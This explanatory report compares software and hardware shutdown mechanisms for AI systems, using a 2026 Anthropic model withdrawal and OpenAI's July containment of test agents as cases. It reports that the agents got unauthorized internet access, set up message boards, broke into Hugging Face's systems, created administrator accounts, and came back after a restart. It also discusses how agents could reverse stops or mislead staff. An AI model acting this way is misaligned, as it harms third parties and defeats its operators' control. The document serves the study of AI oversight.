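Anthropic considered the order a misunderstanding. The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Its view that the order was unnecessary warrants some caution because it was a party to the dispute. The episode shows that a company can withdraw a major model quickly and restore it later.

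A hardware switch would not have helped, because the models weren't resisting and Anthropic could already refuse requests for them. Cutting the power or withholding chip licences could have stopped other models on the same accelerators. Withholding the key to the two models' weights would have been more precise, but it would still have affected American users. Anthropic lacked a reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, which a shutdown chip can't provide.

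### OpenAI's containment of its agents

OpenAI took much longer in July, mainly because it didn't know at first what it had to stop. The dates below come from the technical report and shorter account that OpenAI published together.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes message-board activity and unauthorized internet access by an agent |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and rebuilds the affected software service, which clears the message board |
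| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and create another message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI ends active runs of the test, blocks new ones and connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Staff report that all jobs using the model's family have stopped, and OpenAI locks down the weights |
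| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the model, and to models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and stops one more version from the same family |

Eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert. A faster switch would not have helped during that time, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was an attack to stop. A licence issuer would also have had no reason to refuse a renewal.

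OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI was not running those monitors on this test in July. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident, and the next incident may look different.

After the alert, OpenAI began stopping the test within about a day but took ten days to stop the last known version of the model. Much of that delay seems to have come from finding every job that used it. Cutting power to the research clusters could have stopped unidentified jobs along with the known ones, but it would also have interrupted unrelated research and erased evidence in working memory. Control Room is meant to solve the same problem with a complete list of jobs, and it can do so with far less disruption if the list is complete.

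The rebuild in early July shows why a stop needs a secure way to prevent a restart. OpenAI brought the service back and resumed its tests, and within about two days the agents had internet access again. If a lock had kept the tests off until an outside reviewer approved them, the review might have exposed the problem. But a reviewer who didn't know about the message board might have approved the restart.

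A hardware shutdown would have been most useful on 19 July, after the agents had gained administrator access to the cluster. Staff were then using software to stop agents that had powerful access to some of the same machines. OpenAI succeeded without a physical switch, but agents more determined to stay active might have used their access to restart jobs or mislead the staff. A breaker outside the network would have been a good safeguard against that.

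Neither a hardware nor a software shutdown would have cleaned up everything the agents left behind. In the early hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials on its own systems.

OpenAI did something close to using a dormancy key. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began "rekeying" them, which presumably means encrypting them with new keys. But OpenAI itself controlled the keys, the storage and the accelerators, so no outside keyholder could have blocked a restart.

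### How the two kinds compare

Software shutdown is the better first response to most incidents because it is precise and already available. A physical stop is more useful when operators can no longer trust their own machines.

A software shutdown is easier to test than a hardware one, because an operator can stop one harmless job without disturbing the others. But OpenAI warns that production systems change quickly and that several small changes can combine to create a security gap, so a successful test last month is weak evidence that a software stop will work today. A simple breaker changes less, although testing it means shutting down everything connected to it.

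| | Software stop | Hardware stop |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low on machines the AI system can reach, higher on separate ones | High for a hand-operated breaker or an offline licence key, low for a networked switch |
| Speed after the decision | Seconds for a known job, possibly days if staff have to find every copy | Almost immediate for a breaker at hand, minutes to weeks for an expiring licence |
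| Precision | One request, agent, customer or model | Usually a chip, rack, room or building, though a key to encrypted weights can single out one model |
| Reach | Jobs and accounts that the operator manages, including at distant sites | Equipment behind the breaker, or any chip with a licence lock, even in an unknown location |
| False stops | Often limited to one job, but stop messages also halt harmless agents | More likely to interrupt unrelated work, and a failed licence service could stop many sites |
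| Reversibility | Quick, but a model with administrator access might reverse the stop itself | Requires someone with the key or access to the breaker, and impossible if the response destroys the chip |
| Ease of testing | Easy on one job, but operators must repeat the test after changes | Requires planned downtime, and chip locks have no finished product to test |
| Time to deploy | Available now | Breakers and encrypted weights now, firmware licences in about a year at best, new chip locks in roughly four to eight years |
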